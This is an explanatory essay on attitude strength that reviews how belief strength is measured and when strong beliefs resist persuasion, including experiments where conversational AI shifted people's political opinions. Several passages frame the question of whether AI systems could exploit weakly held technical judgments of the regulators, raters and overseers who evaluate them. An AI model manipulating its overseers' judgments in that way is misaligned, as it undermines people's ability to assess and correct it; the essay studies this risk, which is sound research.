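# Which beliefs AI systems can most easily shift, and why weakly held technical judgments matter

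## What it means for a belief to be weakly held

Attitude strength is a term from social psychology for how firmly a person holds a view. Psychologists use it to explain why a persuasive message changes some of a person's views but not others. Suppose an official who helps write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) believes that humans should stay in charge of AI systems. The official also believes that a company should report a serious AI incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days (American state laws contain both periods). The belief about human control rests on years of thought and affects how the official votes and reads the news, while the belief about 72 hours may date from a single briefing last month.

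The belief about human control is an attitude, as is any support for or opposition to a policy. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, describe an attitude as a general and fairly lasting evaluation, which psychologists usually place on a scale from very negative through neutral to very positive. The belief about 72 hours is closer to a technical judgment, which is a belief about a specialised factual or design question, such as how risky a model is or where a legal threshold should lie. The distinction is not sharp, since the official also favours a 72-hour rule. But research on attitude strength developed through the study of attitudes, and it is an open question whether its findings apply to technical judgments.

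The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty gave a widely used definition of attitude strength in 1995. *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength* (Miller and Peterson, 2004) breaks it into four qualities: a strong attitude persists over time, resists change, affects how a person processes information, and guides what the person does. A weakly held attitude has little of these qualities. An attitude can also have some of them without the others. For example, the official's preference for 72 hours might last for years because nobody argues against it, and still change at the first good objection. For reasons like this, Eaton and colleagues treat "attitude strength" as an umbrella term for several outcomes with different causes.

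### Strength, extremity and salience

A belief's strength is different from its extremity, which is the distance between a person's position and the neutral midpoint of the scale. Suppose the official rates agreement with both beliefs at 95 out of 100, so that the two are equally extreme. If ten minutes with a lobbyist would bring the 72-hour rating down to 50 and leave the other at 95, the 72-hour belief is much weaker. A belief at the midpoint can also be strong, since someone who has studied a question for years and ended up at 50 may be very hard to shift. *Attitude strength as a novel predictor of willful ignorance* (Itzchakov and Haddock, 2026) gives the example of two people who both oppose animal testing. One finds it unpleasant and avoids products tested on animals when possible. The other has researched it at length, regards it as a profound moral violation and protests against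 it.

Extremity and strength tend to go together, so some researchers use one as a stand-in for the other. Eaton and colleagues reproduce data on capital punishment and abortion in which people with more extreme positions also tended to be more certain of them. Certainty here means how sure a person is that their view is clear and correct. It is separate from importance, which is how much the person cares about the attitude.

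Salience here means how much public or personal attention an issue receives. Political scientists have also used the word for an attitude's importance and for how quickly the attitude comes to mind, so Miller and Peterson would prefer more exact terms. Salience describes the issue, whereas strength describes a person's belief about it. Few people think about incident-reporting deadlines, so most views on them are probably weak, but a lawyer who has spent a career on them may hold a very firm view.

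The statement that strong attitudes resist persuasion is true by definition, because resistance is one of the four marks that make an attitude strong. It becomes a testable prediction only when researchers measure strength by something other than resistance, such as certainty or knowledge, and then look at who changes their mind. Luttrell and Sawicki (2020), in *Attitude strength*, distinguish the features that define strength from the attributes that may predict it. They also review conditions under which those attributes fail to predict strength, or predict the opposite. Siev and Petty (2026), in *Attitude strength and consumer behavior*, report similar reversals for certainty.

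In *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022) measured predictors of attitude strength separately from its effects. They asked 477 British adults how certain they were of their attitudes to six habits that protect against COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering, and how important those attitudes were to them. They then measured attitudes and behaviour again over the next two months. Importance was the best predictor of which attitudes lasted and which ones people acted on. The study did not test resistance, because nobody tried to talk the participants out of their views. Studies of AI have begun to make the same separation. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), an experiment with AI-generated search summaries and podcasts, records predictors of strength separately from attitude change.

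### Answers without a settled view

Some survey answers may not express a settled view. The classic evidence comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which used a study that asked the same American voters the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

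Converse learned more from the pattern of the changes than from their number. If people had been slowly changing their minds, their answers in the second interview should have predicted their answers in the third better than the first interview did. The first interview predicted them just as well. Converse argued that the only plausible mixture of people that could produce this result was a core whose opinions never moved and a remainder whose answers varied at random. For example, if 6 people in 20 have fixed views and the other 14 answer at random, the 6 and half of the 14 will land on the same side twice, for a total of 13.

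One question, on whether government or private business should handle matters such as housing and electric power, fitted this model almost perfectly. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate held a real opinion on it. The other questions fitted somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had truly changed their minds. He concluded that large portions of the electorate "do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that political elites had fought over for years. Researchers now call an answer with no real opinion behind it a non-attitude.

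The main reply to Converse was that the survey questions were at fault. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) built a model of survey answers that allows for vague questions and response categories, and found that this vagueness could account for nearly all the inconsistency. Converse already had part of an answer. People who had raised an issue unprompted in the interviews gave much steadier answers to the standard questions on it, so the same wording worked well for people who cared about the subject.

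Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tried to separate the two explanations with American and British surveys. In one American survey, people gave their own positions on four economic policies in 1972 and again in 1976, and also said where the presidential candidates stood. Averaging each person's four answers, which reduces random error, raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61 (1 would be perfect agreement). Even with averaging, the correlation was only 0.36 among people who placed the candidates correctly on none of the policies, compared with 0.88 among people who placed them correctly on all four. Poor wording alone does not easily explain such a gap. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

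In their data, people had steady opinions mainly when they knew which positions belonged to which party and agreed with their own side. People may have no such guide to a reporting deadline while the parties have not taken sides on it. The official could defend the belief about 72 hours for a minute or two, so it is probably not a non-attitude. It is somewhere between a random answer and a conviction, as many technical judgments may be. Answers that change over time show only that a view lacks persistence. Testing whether the person would yield to an argument requires presenting one.

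### How a persuasion experiment works

A persuasion experiment compares people who receive a persuasive message with similar people who do not. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 76,977 British participants and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged between 2 and 10 turns with an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. For the treatment group, the researchers told the model to argue for a particular position. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

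The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards. If the treatment group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is 10 points. In these experiments, models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.34 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60. The control group matters especially for weakly held beliefs, because people with non-attitudes will change their answers between two ratings whether or not an AI argues with them. Random assignment spreads these people across both groups, so their changing answers make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

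Other researchers express the effect in standard deviations, which compare the shift with the spread of opinion in the sample. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. This was about half a point on their five-point scale, and equivalent to a change of 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month. The 21 is not comparable with the 10.60 above, because it measures the share of people who switched between yes and no, while the 10.60 measures how far the average person moved along a scale. A modest average shift can change many votes if many people were already close to switching.

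Some of the measured shift in opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants a month after one of their experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. Opinion ratings are also a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects of AI on both political attitudes and behaviour, but the size of one effect did not predict the size of the other.

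To learn whether the strength of a belief moderates an effect (makes it larger or smaller), researchers have to measure strength before the conversation and then compare the effect among people with strong and weak views. Velez and colleagues measured strength as extremity, or distance from the midpoint of the scale, so their comparison cannot show whether certainty or knowledge moderates the effect.

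Technical judgments are often numbers, and researchers can measure how much advice shifts them by using the weight of advice. This is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance between their first judgment and the advice. If the official starts at 15 days, an AI tool recommends 3, and the official settles on 9, the official has moved 6 of the 12 days, so the weight of advice is one half.

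### A prediction in three claims

Together these ideas suggest a prediction about AI that combines three claims. The first is that persuasion moves weakly held beliefs more than strongly held ones. The second is that conversational AI can exploit this difference. The third is that the judgments of overseers and regulators are often weakly held. An overseer here is a person who tests, rates, audits or approves AI systems, inside or outside the company that builds them. Each claim needs its own test. Weak beliefs could be easy to move without AI having any special power over them, and regulators could hold firm views even if the first two claims are true.

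Weakly held beliefs may be easier to change because people who have barely thought about a subject have few objections to a message about it. People who know and care about the subject can produce objections as they receive the message, which psychologists call counterarguing. According to *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023), researchers long assumed that virtually all persuasion techniques would work better on weaker attitudes, but recent research suggests some may work better on stronger ones.

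AI could exploit the difference between weak and strong beliefs only if it moved weak ones more. One well-known result suggests it may not. Itzchakov and Haddock describe a study in which people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and it fell whether it had started out strong or weak. If that pattern held generally, weak beliefs would still move, but they would be no more vulnerable to AI than strong ones.

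AI persuasion also depends on whether and how often a persuasive message reaches a person, so even weakly held views may hardly shift if such messages are rare. Velez and colleagues chose to study universal basic income partly because it is a low-salience issue on which many Americans were unlikely to have formed firm views. An everyday AI assistant argued for it covertly, and only when the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of use moved attitudes by just 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation.

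The claim about overseers and regulators is about different people from the voters and survey participants in most of this research. Converse expected political elites to hold far steadier views than the public, and guessed that 18 congressmen in 20 would take the same position on an issue two years later. He inferred this from their voting records and had no repeated interviews with them. His guess also concerns issues on which politicians vote repeatedly, whereas questions about advanced AI are often new to the people who must answer them.

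Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that even sophisticated people may lack stable opinions on questions they have not considered before. They focus on the people who rate AI answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train models on the ratings. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This is evidence that some of these judgments do not persist, but it does not show that an AI could change the raters' minds. The researchers also accept that many ratings rest on stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better than the other. An overseer could well be sure which of two answers is better but unsure how dangerous the model that wrote them is.

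## How to measure the strength of a belief

Researchers estimate a belief's strength from indicators, which are features that strong beliefs tend to have and that can be measured before a conversation with an AI starts. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, point out that someone can score high on an indicator and still change their mind easily.

Researchers can ask people to describe their own belief, or they can observe what people do with it. The table gives example wordings for both approaches across seven indicators, using the case of the official who thinks companies should report serious AI incidents within 72 hours.

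| Indicator | Question for a self-report | What a researcher could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How important is the reporting deadline to you personally? | Whether the person raises the subject unprompted |
| Certainty | How sure are you that 72 hours is right? | How often the person hedges when explaining the view |
| Knowledge | How much do you know about incident reporting? | Score on a factual quiz |
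| Accessibility | How quickly does your opinion come to mind? | Seconds between the question and the answer |
| Ambivalence | How torn do you feel about the deadline? | Whether the person sees both good and bad points in it |
| Prior thought | How much had you thought about this before today? | Notes or drafts in which the person worked on the question |
| Moral conviction | How far does your view rest on your sense of right and wrong? | Share of moral reasons among the reasons the person gives |

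The observed measures of knowledge, accessibility and ambivalence have a long history. The other entries in the right-hand column are possible measures that are less studied. Ordinary surveys can include a few such questions, and Roberts (2017) proposed some for the 2018 questionnaire of MOSAiCH, a Swiss social survey.

### What each indicator captures

The word "personally" matters in the question about importance. Miller and Peterson describe research that compared an issue's importance to the person with its importance to the country. People who cared about an issue personally were more likely to vote on it, write to politicians about it and give money to lobbying groups. Believing that it mattered to the country had no such effect. An official may sincerely call AI safety a national priority but care little about the length of a reporting deadline.

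Ratings of importance can also change within minutes. In an experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, some participants imagined being in a car accident and drew it, while others imagined and drew a holiday that went badly. The accident group then rated traffic safety as more important. For the same reason, an official who answers a survey in the week after a serious AI incident might rate reporting rules as more important than usual.

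Certainty has two parts. Clarity is the sense of knowing what one's opinion is, and correctness is the sense that the opinion is right and that others should share it. Students who learned that most students agreed with them about a university policy became more certain, particularly that they were correct, although they had learned nothing new about the policy.

A person's certainty can change while their position stays the same. In another experiment, participants wrote objections to a message they disagreed with. Everyone read the same arguments, but the researchers led some participants to believe the arguments were strong and others to believe they were weak. Neither group moved toward the message, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original view. A study that recorded only people's positions before and after a conversation with an AI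 would miss this change.

Researchers can measure knowledge with a quiz, or by asking people to list everything that comes to mind about a subject. Tormala and Rucker report that how much people feel they know often correlates only weakly with how much they do know. In one experiment, participants who read three arguments for a new department store felt better informed about it if they had first read one argument for a different store rather than six.

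Accessibility is how easily an attitude comes to mind. In telephone surveys, researchers time the gap between the end of the question and the start of the answer. In laboratories, they often use a less direct task, where people decide as fast as they can whether strings of letters are words, some of which relate to the attitude. Since some people answer everything quickly, it makes sense to compare each person's time with their speed on other questions. Repetition also speeds people up. Participants who wrote down their opinion of some puzzles three times were later faster to give it than those who wrote it once, so a long questionnaire can make a belief more accessible.

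Ambivalence means having both positive and negative reactions to the same thing. An ordinary scale conceals it, because someone who sees strong arguments on both sides and someone who does not care may both choose the midpoint. To separate them, researchers ask people to rate the good points alone and then the bad points alone. A formula that Thompson and colleagues published in 1995 combines the positive rating P and the negative rating N:

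ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

With ratings from 0 to 4, two ratings of 4 give a score of 4, two ratings of 0 give 0, and one of each gives −2. The formula does not fully match how torn people feel. In a 2017 experiment, 13 groups each read 12 traits of a stranger, and the mix ranged from all positive to all negative across the groups. According to the formula, ambivalence should peak at six positive and six negative traits, but participants felt most torn at seven positive and five negative.

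People's reports of how much they have thought about an issue are easy to distort. Researchers asked participants to list their thoughts about an issue, then told some that they had listed more than most people. These participants believed they had thought harder and became more certain of their attitudes. False feedback affects moral conviction in a similar way. People led to believe that their attitude rested on morality rather than tradition formed intentions that matched the attitude more closely.

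### Self-reports and observations

The psychologist John Bassili argued in 1996 that observed measures are better than self-reports. An index of observed extremity, ambivalence and accessibility was better than a similar index of self-reports at predicting whether attitudes would last and withstand counterarguments. He also thought that certainty and importance are inherently subjective, so researchers can measure them only by asking. Miller and Peterson disagree on both points. They cite a comparison by Holbrook and Krosnick (2003), in which self-reported and observed measures of the same indicator were virtually uncorrelated and predicted different outcomes. If that is right, neither kind of measure is better for every purpose.

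Petty, Siev and Briñol take a similar view in their 2023 review. Psychologists used to classify some indicators as structural, meaning they describe the attitude's structure in memory, and others as subjective, meaning they describe the person's opinion of the attitude. They propose that researchers can measure every indicator both ways, and that both measures are useful. For example, the structural measure of knowledge is the information a person can recall, and the subjective measure is how informed the person feels.

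Holbrook and Krosnick's result supports measuring both self-reported and observed knowledge, but they concluded that the two are different constructs. If a study found that how informed people felt made no difference to how much an AI persuaded them, their quiz scores might still have made one.

### One dimension or several

If all the indicators reflected a single underlying strength, researchers could average them to cancel out some of their errors. Attitude researchers have long argued about whether the indicators do reflect a single strength, and Eaton and colleagues side with those who think they do not.

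Much of the evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many measures. Tormala and Rucker cite Visser, Bizer and Krosnick (2006) and a 1993 study as evidence that no single hidden quantity explains the indicators. The indicators are related, but the correlations between them are usually modest.

Factor analysis alone might not show whether the indicators measure one quantity or several, because poor measures of a single quantity can also correlate weakly. Experiments provide a separate test. Researchers have changed people's certainty without affecting their ambivalence, which should not happen if both measured the same thing. The indicators also have different causes. Agreement from other people raises certainty, while imagining oneself in an accident raises importance.

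People who consider an issue important can even know less about it than people who don't. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports a national Gallup poll about the American government's budget. Among people who thought a balanced budget was very important, 65 percent knew that the budget was not balanced, compared with 85 percent of people who thought it was not important. This is a rough illustration, since people may have been judging importance to the country rather than to themselves.

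A combined score can still help with prediction, as Bassili's index did, but it cannot show which indicator predicts best, and it can dilute that indicator with weaker ones. Conner and colleagues could identify importance as the best predictor only because they had kept it separate from certainty. A researcher who wants a single score should therefore also report each indicator separately, and should choose the indicators before seeing who changed their mind.

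### Three behavioural tests

Researchers can also test a belief by checking whether a person's answers stay the same. The simplest way is to ask the same question again later, as was done after about two years in the voter surveys that Converse studied. For the official, a few weeks might work better. After a day, people may remember and repeat their first answer, and after two years they may have changed their minds for good reasons.

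A person with a firm belief may still answer questions about it inconsistently. Alwin and Krosnick's *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* found that reliability, or how consistently a question measures an attitude, varied with the topic and the person. Older people and people with less schooling gave the least reliable answers. Some of them may have had firm views but trouble with the question. Asking about the same belief in several ways helps to distinguish a weak belief from trouble with the question.

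Another test is to change the wording or the answer options. In 1978 the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who answered "don't know" was 4.7 percent when interviewers did not mention that option and 22.4 percent when they did. Roughly one person in six, then, would name a position if that seemed to be expected but would decline if offered "don't know" as an answer.

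To test how firmly regulators hold a technical judgment, a researcher could ask half of a group to choose among deadlines of 24, 48 and 72 hours, and the other half among 3, 7 and 15 days. If the typical answer moved from 48 hours to 7 days, few of the regulators could have had a firm view. Question wording has also affected answers in surveys of AI researchers. The test is more informative about groups than about individuals, because each person normally sees only one version. It is also a limited guide to the strength of a belief. When researchers checked whether indicators of strength predict who is swayed by the form of a question, different indicators mattered for different effects, and combining them did not predict reliably who would be swayed.

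The most drastic test is to ask about something that does not exist. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up, should be repealed. One third of respondents gave an opinion for or against repeal (University of Cincinnati, 2019), and Bishop called such answers pseudo-opinions. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that the share fell to about one in ten when interviewers explicitly offered people the chance to say they had no opinion.

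Sturgis and Smith ran their own version in Britain with an invented Monetary Control Bill, and a significant minority again took a position. People who scored well on a political knowledge quiz were less likely to do so, but people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to. The link with interest was stronger when the interviewer had asked about interest first, perhaps because people who have just said they follow politics feel they ought to have a view. UnHerd (2021) reports a related study in which Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green asked people whether they had heard of new political parties, some of them made up, and found that paying close attention to politics does not guarantee accuracy.

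These answers differ from the random answers in Converse's model. Sturgis and Smith argue that people work out what the bill probably means and then answer according to their party loyalties and current political debates. A pseudo-opinion can therefore sound reasonable and fit the person's other views, which makes it hard to recognise from the answer alone.

The same method could work with overseers. A researcher could ask them to rate the usefulness of six safety tests for AI models, one of them made up, and tell them so afterwards. The result would show how readily each person gives an opinion on something they know nothing about, but not how strongly they hold their views on the five real tests.

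### How measurement goes wrong

Many persuasion studies record only people's positions, so strength can only be estimated from extremity, the distance of a position from the midpoint of the scale. Tormala and Rucker regard extremity as one of several predictors of strength and think the evidence for this outweighs the evidence against it, but they also report that extremity has almost no correlation with knowledge. People can become more extreme just by repeating their view or discussing it with others who share it. They may also agree strongly with a statement they have never had to defend, such as that brushing one's teeth every day is useful.

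Extreme answers are also hard to interpret because the scale has limits. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points, so an AI arguing for the position that person already holds will have little measurable effect, which could be mistaken for resistance. Extreme answers can also occur by chance. A person who usually answers around 70 might answer 90 one day and later return to about 70, and a researcher who relied on the 90 would overestimate the strength of the belief.

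Certainty is an unreliable measure of knowledge, even among experts. Agreement from colleagues can make people surer whether or not the colleagues are well informed. An expert in machine learning could be very sure about reporting deadlines but know little about how companies investigate incidents. The experiment on agreement involved students, so it does not show how common this is among experts. Polls do show that many members of the public have opinions on subjects they know little about. In the Gallup poll, 96 percent of people had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but only 3 percent knew the approximate size of the deficit. Smith also describes a 1956 study in Illinois in which misinformed people had opinions just as often as informed people.

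Researchers also can't infer the strength of a belief from a person's job title. Two people with the title "AI policy adviser" may have spent years on different subjects, and one person may hold firm views on cybersecurity tests and hardly any on biological ones. According to Smith, whether someone answers consistently depends mainly on how central the issue is to their thinking, and someone with little education can have a settled view on an issue central to them. Researchers therefore have to measure strength separately for each person and each belief.

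### A profile of two beliefs

Suppose a researcher measures two of the official's beliefs before the official talks to an AI. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Measure | Humans should stay in charge of AI | Companies should report within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (0 to 100) | 95 | 95 |
| Importance (self-report, 0 to 10) | 9 | 3 |
| Certainty (self-report, 0 to 10) | 9 | 8 |
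| Knowledge (correct answers out of 10) | 7 | 2 |
| Accessibility (seconds to answer) | 1.5 | 4 |

The two beliefs look equally strong by agreement rating and almost equally strong by certainty, but they differ greatly on the other three indicators. The official cares little about the deadline, knows little about it and takes longer to answer. If everyone at the official's one briefing agreed on 72 hours, that could explain the high certainty.

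To average the indicators, the researcher first has to convert answer times to the same scale as the others. For example, an answer in one second could score 10 points, with 2 points subtracted for each further second, so that 1.5 seconds scores 9 and 4 seconds scores 4. The belief about human control then averages 8.5, and the belief about the deadline averages 4.25. This conversion rule is arbitrary, and a different one would give different averages.

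Suppose a colleague also favours 72 hours but scores 8 for importance, 3 for certainty, 4 for knowledge and 2 for speed, which again averages 4.25. People tend to seek out and think carefully about information on issues they consider important, and they usually examine it more closely when they feel unsure. So the colleague would probably read an AI's argument about deadlines carefully, while the official might only skim it.

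## Whether strong attitudes resist persuasion

A single persuasive message usually changes attitudes only a little. Albarracin and Shavitt (2018), in *Attitudes and Attitude Change*, reviewed meta-analyses, which combine many studies on one question. They put the typical effect of a message or programme at about 0.22 standard deviations, across subjects as different as driving safety and workplace diversity. With an effect of that size, about 59 percent of recipients have a more favourable attitude than the average person who didn't receive the message or programme.

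This average combines people with strong attitudes and people with weak ones. It could mean that everyone moves a little, or that a few people with weak attitudes move a lot while the rest don't move. If most of the movement comes from weak attitudes, a good argument might change the official's belief in a 72-hour deadline but should not change their belief in human control over AI.

### How people resist a message

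The best-known form of resistance is counterarguing. In a study of a message about the death penalty, participants listed their thoughts in response. Most often they argued against the message, reminded themselves of reasons for their own view, or criticised the source. Both counterarguing and negative feelings predicted resistance. Zuwerink and Devine (1996) had already drawn attention to feelings in the subtitle of *Attitude importance and resistance to persuasion*, "It's not just the thought that counts". According to *Let me think about it* (2023), which examines eight strategies for resisting political messages, researchers have too often reduced resistance to counterarguing.

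If a lobbyist tells the official that AI systems should be able to overrule their operators in an emergency, the official can probably object by citing an automated system that failed. But the official may have no reply to the claim that no company can find the cause of an incident in 72 hours.

A belief is also harder to change when other beliefs depend on it. DeAngelis (2012), in *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, traces this idea to Converse, who argued that people think most about subjects that affect their goals, and that this thinking links a belief to a larger system. The official might have to rethink who is accountable for government decisions in order to give up on human control, but could move from 72 hours to 15 days without changing any other belief. Links to values can have a similar effect. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, describes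 an experiment with a message about fraternities and sororities, a subject linked to many college students' values. The students read the message carefully but defensively, and it had little influence on them.

Commitment to a position may lead to a different kind of resistance than embeddedness, which is how closely an attitude is linked to a person's self-image, values and knowledge. Pomerantz, Chaiken and Tordesillas (1995), in *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes*, measured five indicators of attitude strength and found that they fell into these two groups. People high in commitment judged evidence in a way that favoured their own side and became more extreme. People high in embeddedness looked for more information and thought about it in a less one-sided way, although they remembered it selectively. Both kinds of people intended to act on their attitudes, so both would count as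 having strong attitudes, but those high in embeddedness might be more willing to listen to a persuader.

The two groups came from a factor analysis, which can group distinct indicators together. In data on capital punishment and abortion that Eaton and colleagues reproduce, one factor analysis grouped importance with knowledge, but a stricter test favoured a model that separated them. Importance and knowledge may therefore affect resistance differently, even though they often occur together.

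Resistance can begin before people read any arguments, because they choose what to read. In a 1998 experiment that Wood describes, participants motivated to defend their own position chose arguments that supported it and reported more extreme attitudes afterwards. Participants motivated to be accurate chose arguments from both sides and ended up close to neutral. Albarracin and Shavitt also report that people defend their beliefs more when they care less about accuracy. An official who has to justify a deadline to a court could therefore read an opposing argument more openly than someone who has campaigned for that deadline.

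People also resist persuasion more when those around them share their view. Eaton and colleagues describe experiments in which students discussed campus issues, such as unannounced searches of dormitories, in small groups by computer. The researchers controlled what the other members appeared to think, so that some students were in groups that agreed with them and others were in divided groups. When all the students later received a message against their own view, those from the divided groups changed their minds more. Surveys of people's real friends and colleagues showed the same pattern, including in nationally representative samples. Agreement could have this effect by making people surer that they are right, or by exposing them to disapproval if they change sides. The official's view from one briefing could therefore be fairly resistant if everyone in the office holds it.

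### A Bayesian model of persuasion

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief from new evidence, gives a precise version of the claim that strong beliefs move less. Suppose a regulator rates the risk from a new AI model at 30 out of 100, then reads a consultant's report that puts it at 80. The initial rating is called the prior. How far it should move depends on how sure the regulator is and how reliable such reports usually are.

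The model expresses both as standard deviations. A prior with a standard deviation of 5 means that the regulator is about two-thirds sure that the right number lies between 25 and 35. With a standard deviation of 25, the same range is 5 to 55. Let the report have a standard deviation of 40, because consultants' estimates often miss by a wide margin. If both kinds of uncertainty follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then

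shift = (message − prior) × prior variance / (prior variance + message variance)

where the variance is the standard deviation squared.

The formula is equivalent to averaging the prior and the message, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. With a prior standard deviation of 25, the prior's variance is 625 and the message's is 1,600, so the prior counts 2.56 times as much as the message. The updated rating is (2.56 × 30 + 80) / 3.56, or about 44, which is a shift of 14 points. The table gives the shift for other values.

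| Standard deviation of the prior | Share of the distance moved | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| 15 | 12% | 6.2 |
| 25 | 28% | 14.0 |
| 40 | 50% | 25.0 |

The middle column is the weight of advice, so researchers can compare it directly with what people do. They could estimate the standard deviation by asking each person for a range they are two-thirds sure contains the right answer.

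In this model, the first message has the largest effect. Reading the report reduces the standard deviation of the regulator who began at 25 to about 21. A second, independent report that also gives a rating of 80 would shift the regulator's rating by about 8 points, compared with 14 for the first. If the second report only repeats the first, it contains no new evidence and should have no effect.

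Expertise complicates the prediction, because an expert can hold a firmer belief than a novice and still move further when the evidence is good. Experts are usually surer of their prior, which reduces the shift, but they may also be better at checking a report, and a report that passes the check is less uncertain. Suppose an expert's prior has a standard deviation of 10. If the report's standard deviation is still 40, the expert moves by about 3 points. If the expert can follow the report's methods and this reduces its standard deviation to 15, the expert moves by about 15 points, slightly more than the novice's 14.

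The formula has no term for how much the regulator cares. Importance could still affect the shift through the message variance, since Albarracin and Shavitt report that people demand a lot of evidence before they give up views they cherish. If the novice regulator treated an unwelcome report as having a standard deviation of 80 rather than 40, the shift would fall from 14 points to about 4. The formula also assumes that people weigh evidence sensibly, but they may change their views for other reasons, such as liking the consultant.

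### Importance

Eaton and colleagues cite studies from 1957 and 1975, as well as Zuwerink and Devine's, as evidence that important attitudes resist persuasion. They also describe a 2007 study that compared importance with knowledge. Participants read conflicting evidence on an issue, and the researchers measured how far their attitudes moved toward the middle. People who considered the issue important moved less (the coefficient was −0.17), while people who knew more about it moved more (0.12), although the estimate for knowledge fell just short of statistical significance.

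A composite score of attitude strength could have hidden this result, because importance and knowledge had opposite effects. In that study, people found a policy important when it affected their own interests, mattered to people close to them or involved their core values. Their knowledge depended on how closely they followed the news.

People who considered the issue important wanted to learn more about it, but those who only knew a lot about it did not. People who consider an issue important may therefore encounter more arguments about it but be less affected by each one. The political scientist John Zaller included similar opposing effects in his model of how people receive and accept messages.

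The 2007 study measured how important an issue was to people and did not assign importance at random, so people who care about an issue may differ in other ways from people who don't, such as in how many of their friends agree with them. The experiments on discussion groups suggest that friends' agreement could produce some of the resistance by itself.

### Certainty

Psychologists often describe the link between certainty and resistance to persuasion as well established. Koriat and Adiv (2011) cite Bassili's 1996 research as showing that certainty and speed of response are among the best predictors of whether an attitude will change or last. Bassili also found that an index of self-reports predicted worse than observed measures, but this is compatible with the finding about certainty because the index did not include it.

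Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, ran one of the few experiments that raised or lowered certainty before presenting an opposing message. They found that both parts of certainty, clarity and correctness, increased resistance. To change participants' sense of correctness, the researchers told them that either most students or only a few shared their view.

DeAngelis objects that this feedback changed both how certain students were and how popular the opposing message seemed. Students who heard that most people agreed with them could infer that the message expressed a minority opinion, and other research has found minority messages less persuasive. The difference in resistance might have come from the message's apparent popularity rather than the students' certainty.

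DeAngelis tried to avoid this problem in an experiment on whether Michigan State University should raise its tuition fees. Some students first spent seven minutes thinking and writing about fees, which was expected to make them more certain but did not. At least a week later, about half of the 160 who returned read a message in favour of higher fees. On a seven-point scale, readers moved an average of 0.58 points toward higher fees, compared with 0.04 for students who had read nothing about fees.

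The experiment did not find that the message had a smaller effect on students who had been more certain of their view. For each extra point of certainty on a seven-point scale, the estimated effect rose by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.34, so the data are also consistent with each extra point of certainty reducing the effect by about half of the 0.46 points estimated in that analysis. An experiment of this size can detect an overall effect more easily than differences in the effect between students.

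Students who were more certain of their attitudes did give steadier answers. Each extra point of certainty roughly halved the odds that a student's attitude score would change at all between the two surveys. This held whether or not the student had read the message, so it is evidence that attitudes held with certainty last longer, but it leaves open whether they resist persuasion.

People can also become surer of their view when they believe they have resisted a strong argument, as the earlier experiment on written objections found. In related experiments, this happened when the message came from an expert but not when it came from someone with little expertise, and mainly among people who had thought hard about the message. Their added certainty affected how they responded to later attacks. So a failed attempt to persuade the official about 72 hours could make a second attempt harder, even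 though the official's stated position had not changed.

The effect of doubt is easier to see when a belief concerns a plain fact. Wood describes a 1996 experiment in which researchers falsely accused participants of a careless act while typing data into a computer. Participants who had been typing fast, and so were unsure what they had done, accepted a witness's false report and confessed. More than half later told someone else they had done it, and more than a third made up details to explain how. They had little basis for believing they were innocent, and one confident witness was enough to change their minds.

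### Knowledge

In the study of conflicting evidence, people who knew more changed their attitudes more. Evidence from election campaigns suggests the opposite. In research published in 2023, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that messages about a candidate moved voters more when voters knew less about that candidate. In the 2020 American presidential election, messages about Joe Biden therefore had larger effects than messages about Donald Trump.

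The Bayesian model can explain both results. Voters had heard a lot about Trump, so another message was likely to repeat something they already knew, and their opinions of him rested on so much information that even a new fact would change them little. The conflicting evidence in the other study was probably new to most participants, and those who knew the subject may have been better able to judge it. On this account, a message's effect depends on whether it tells the person anything new and whether the person can evaluate it.

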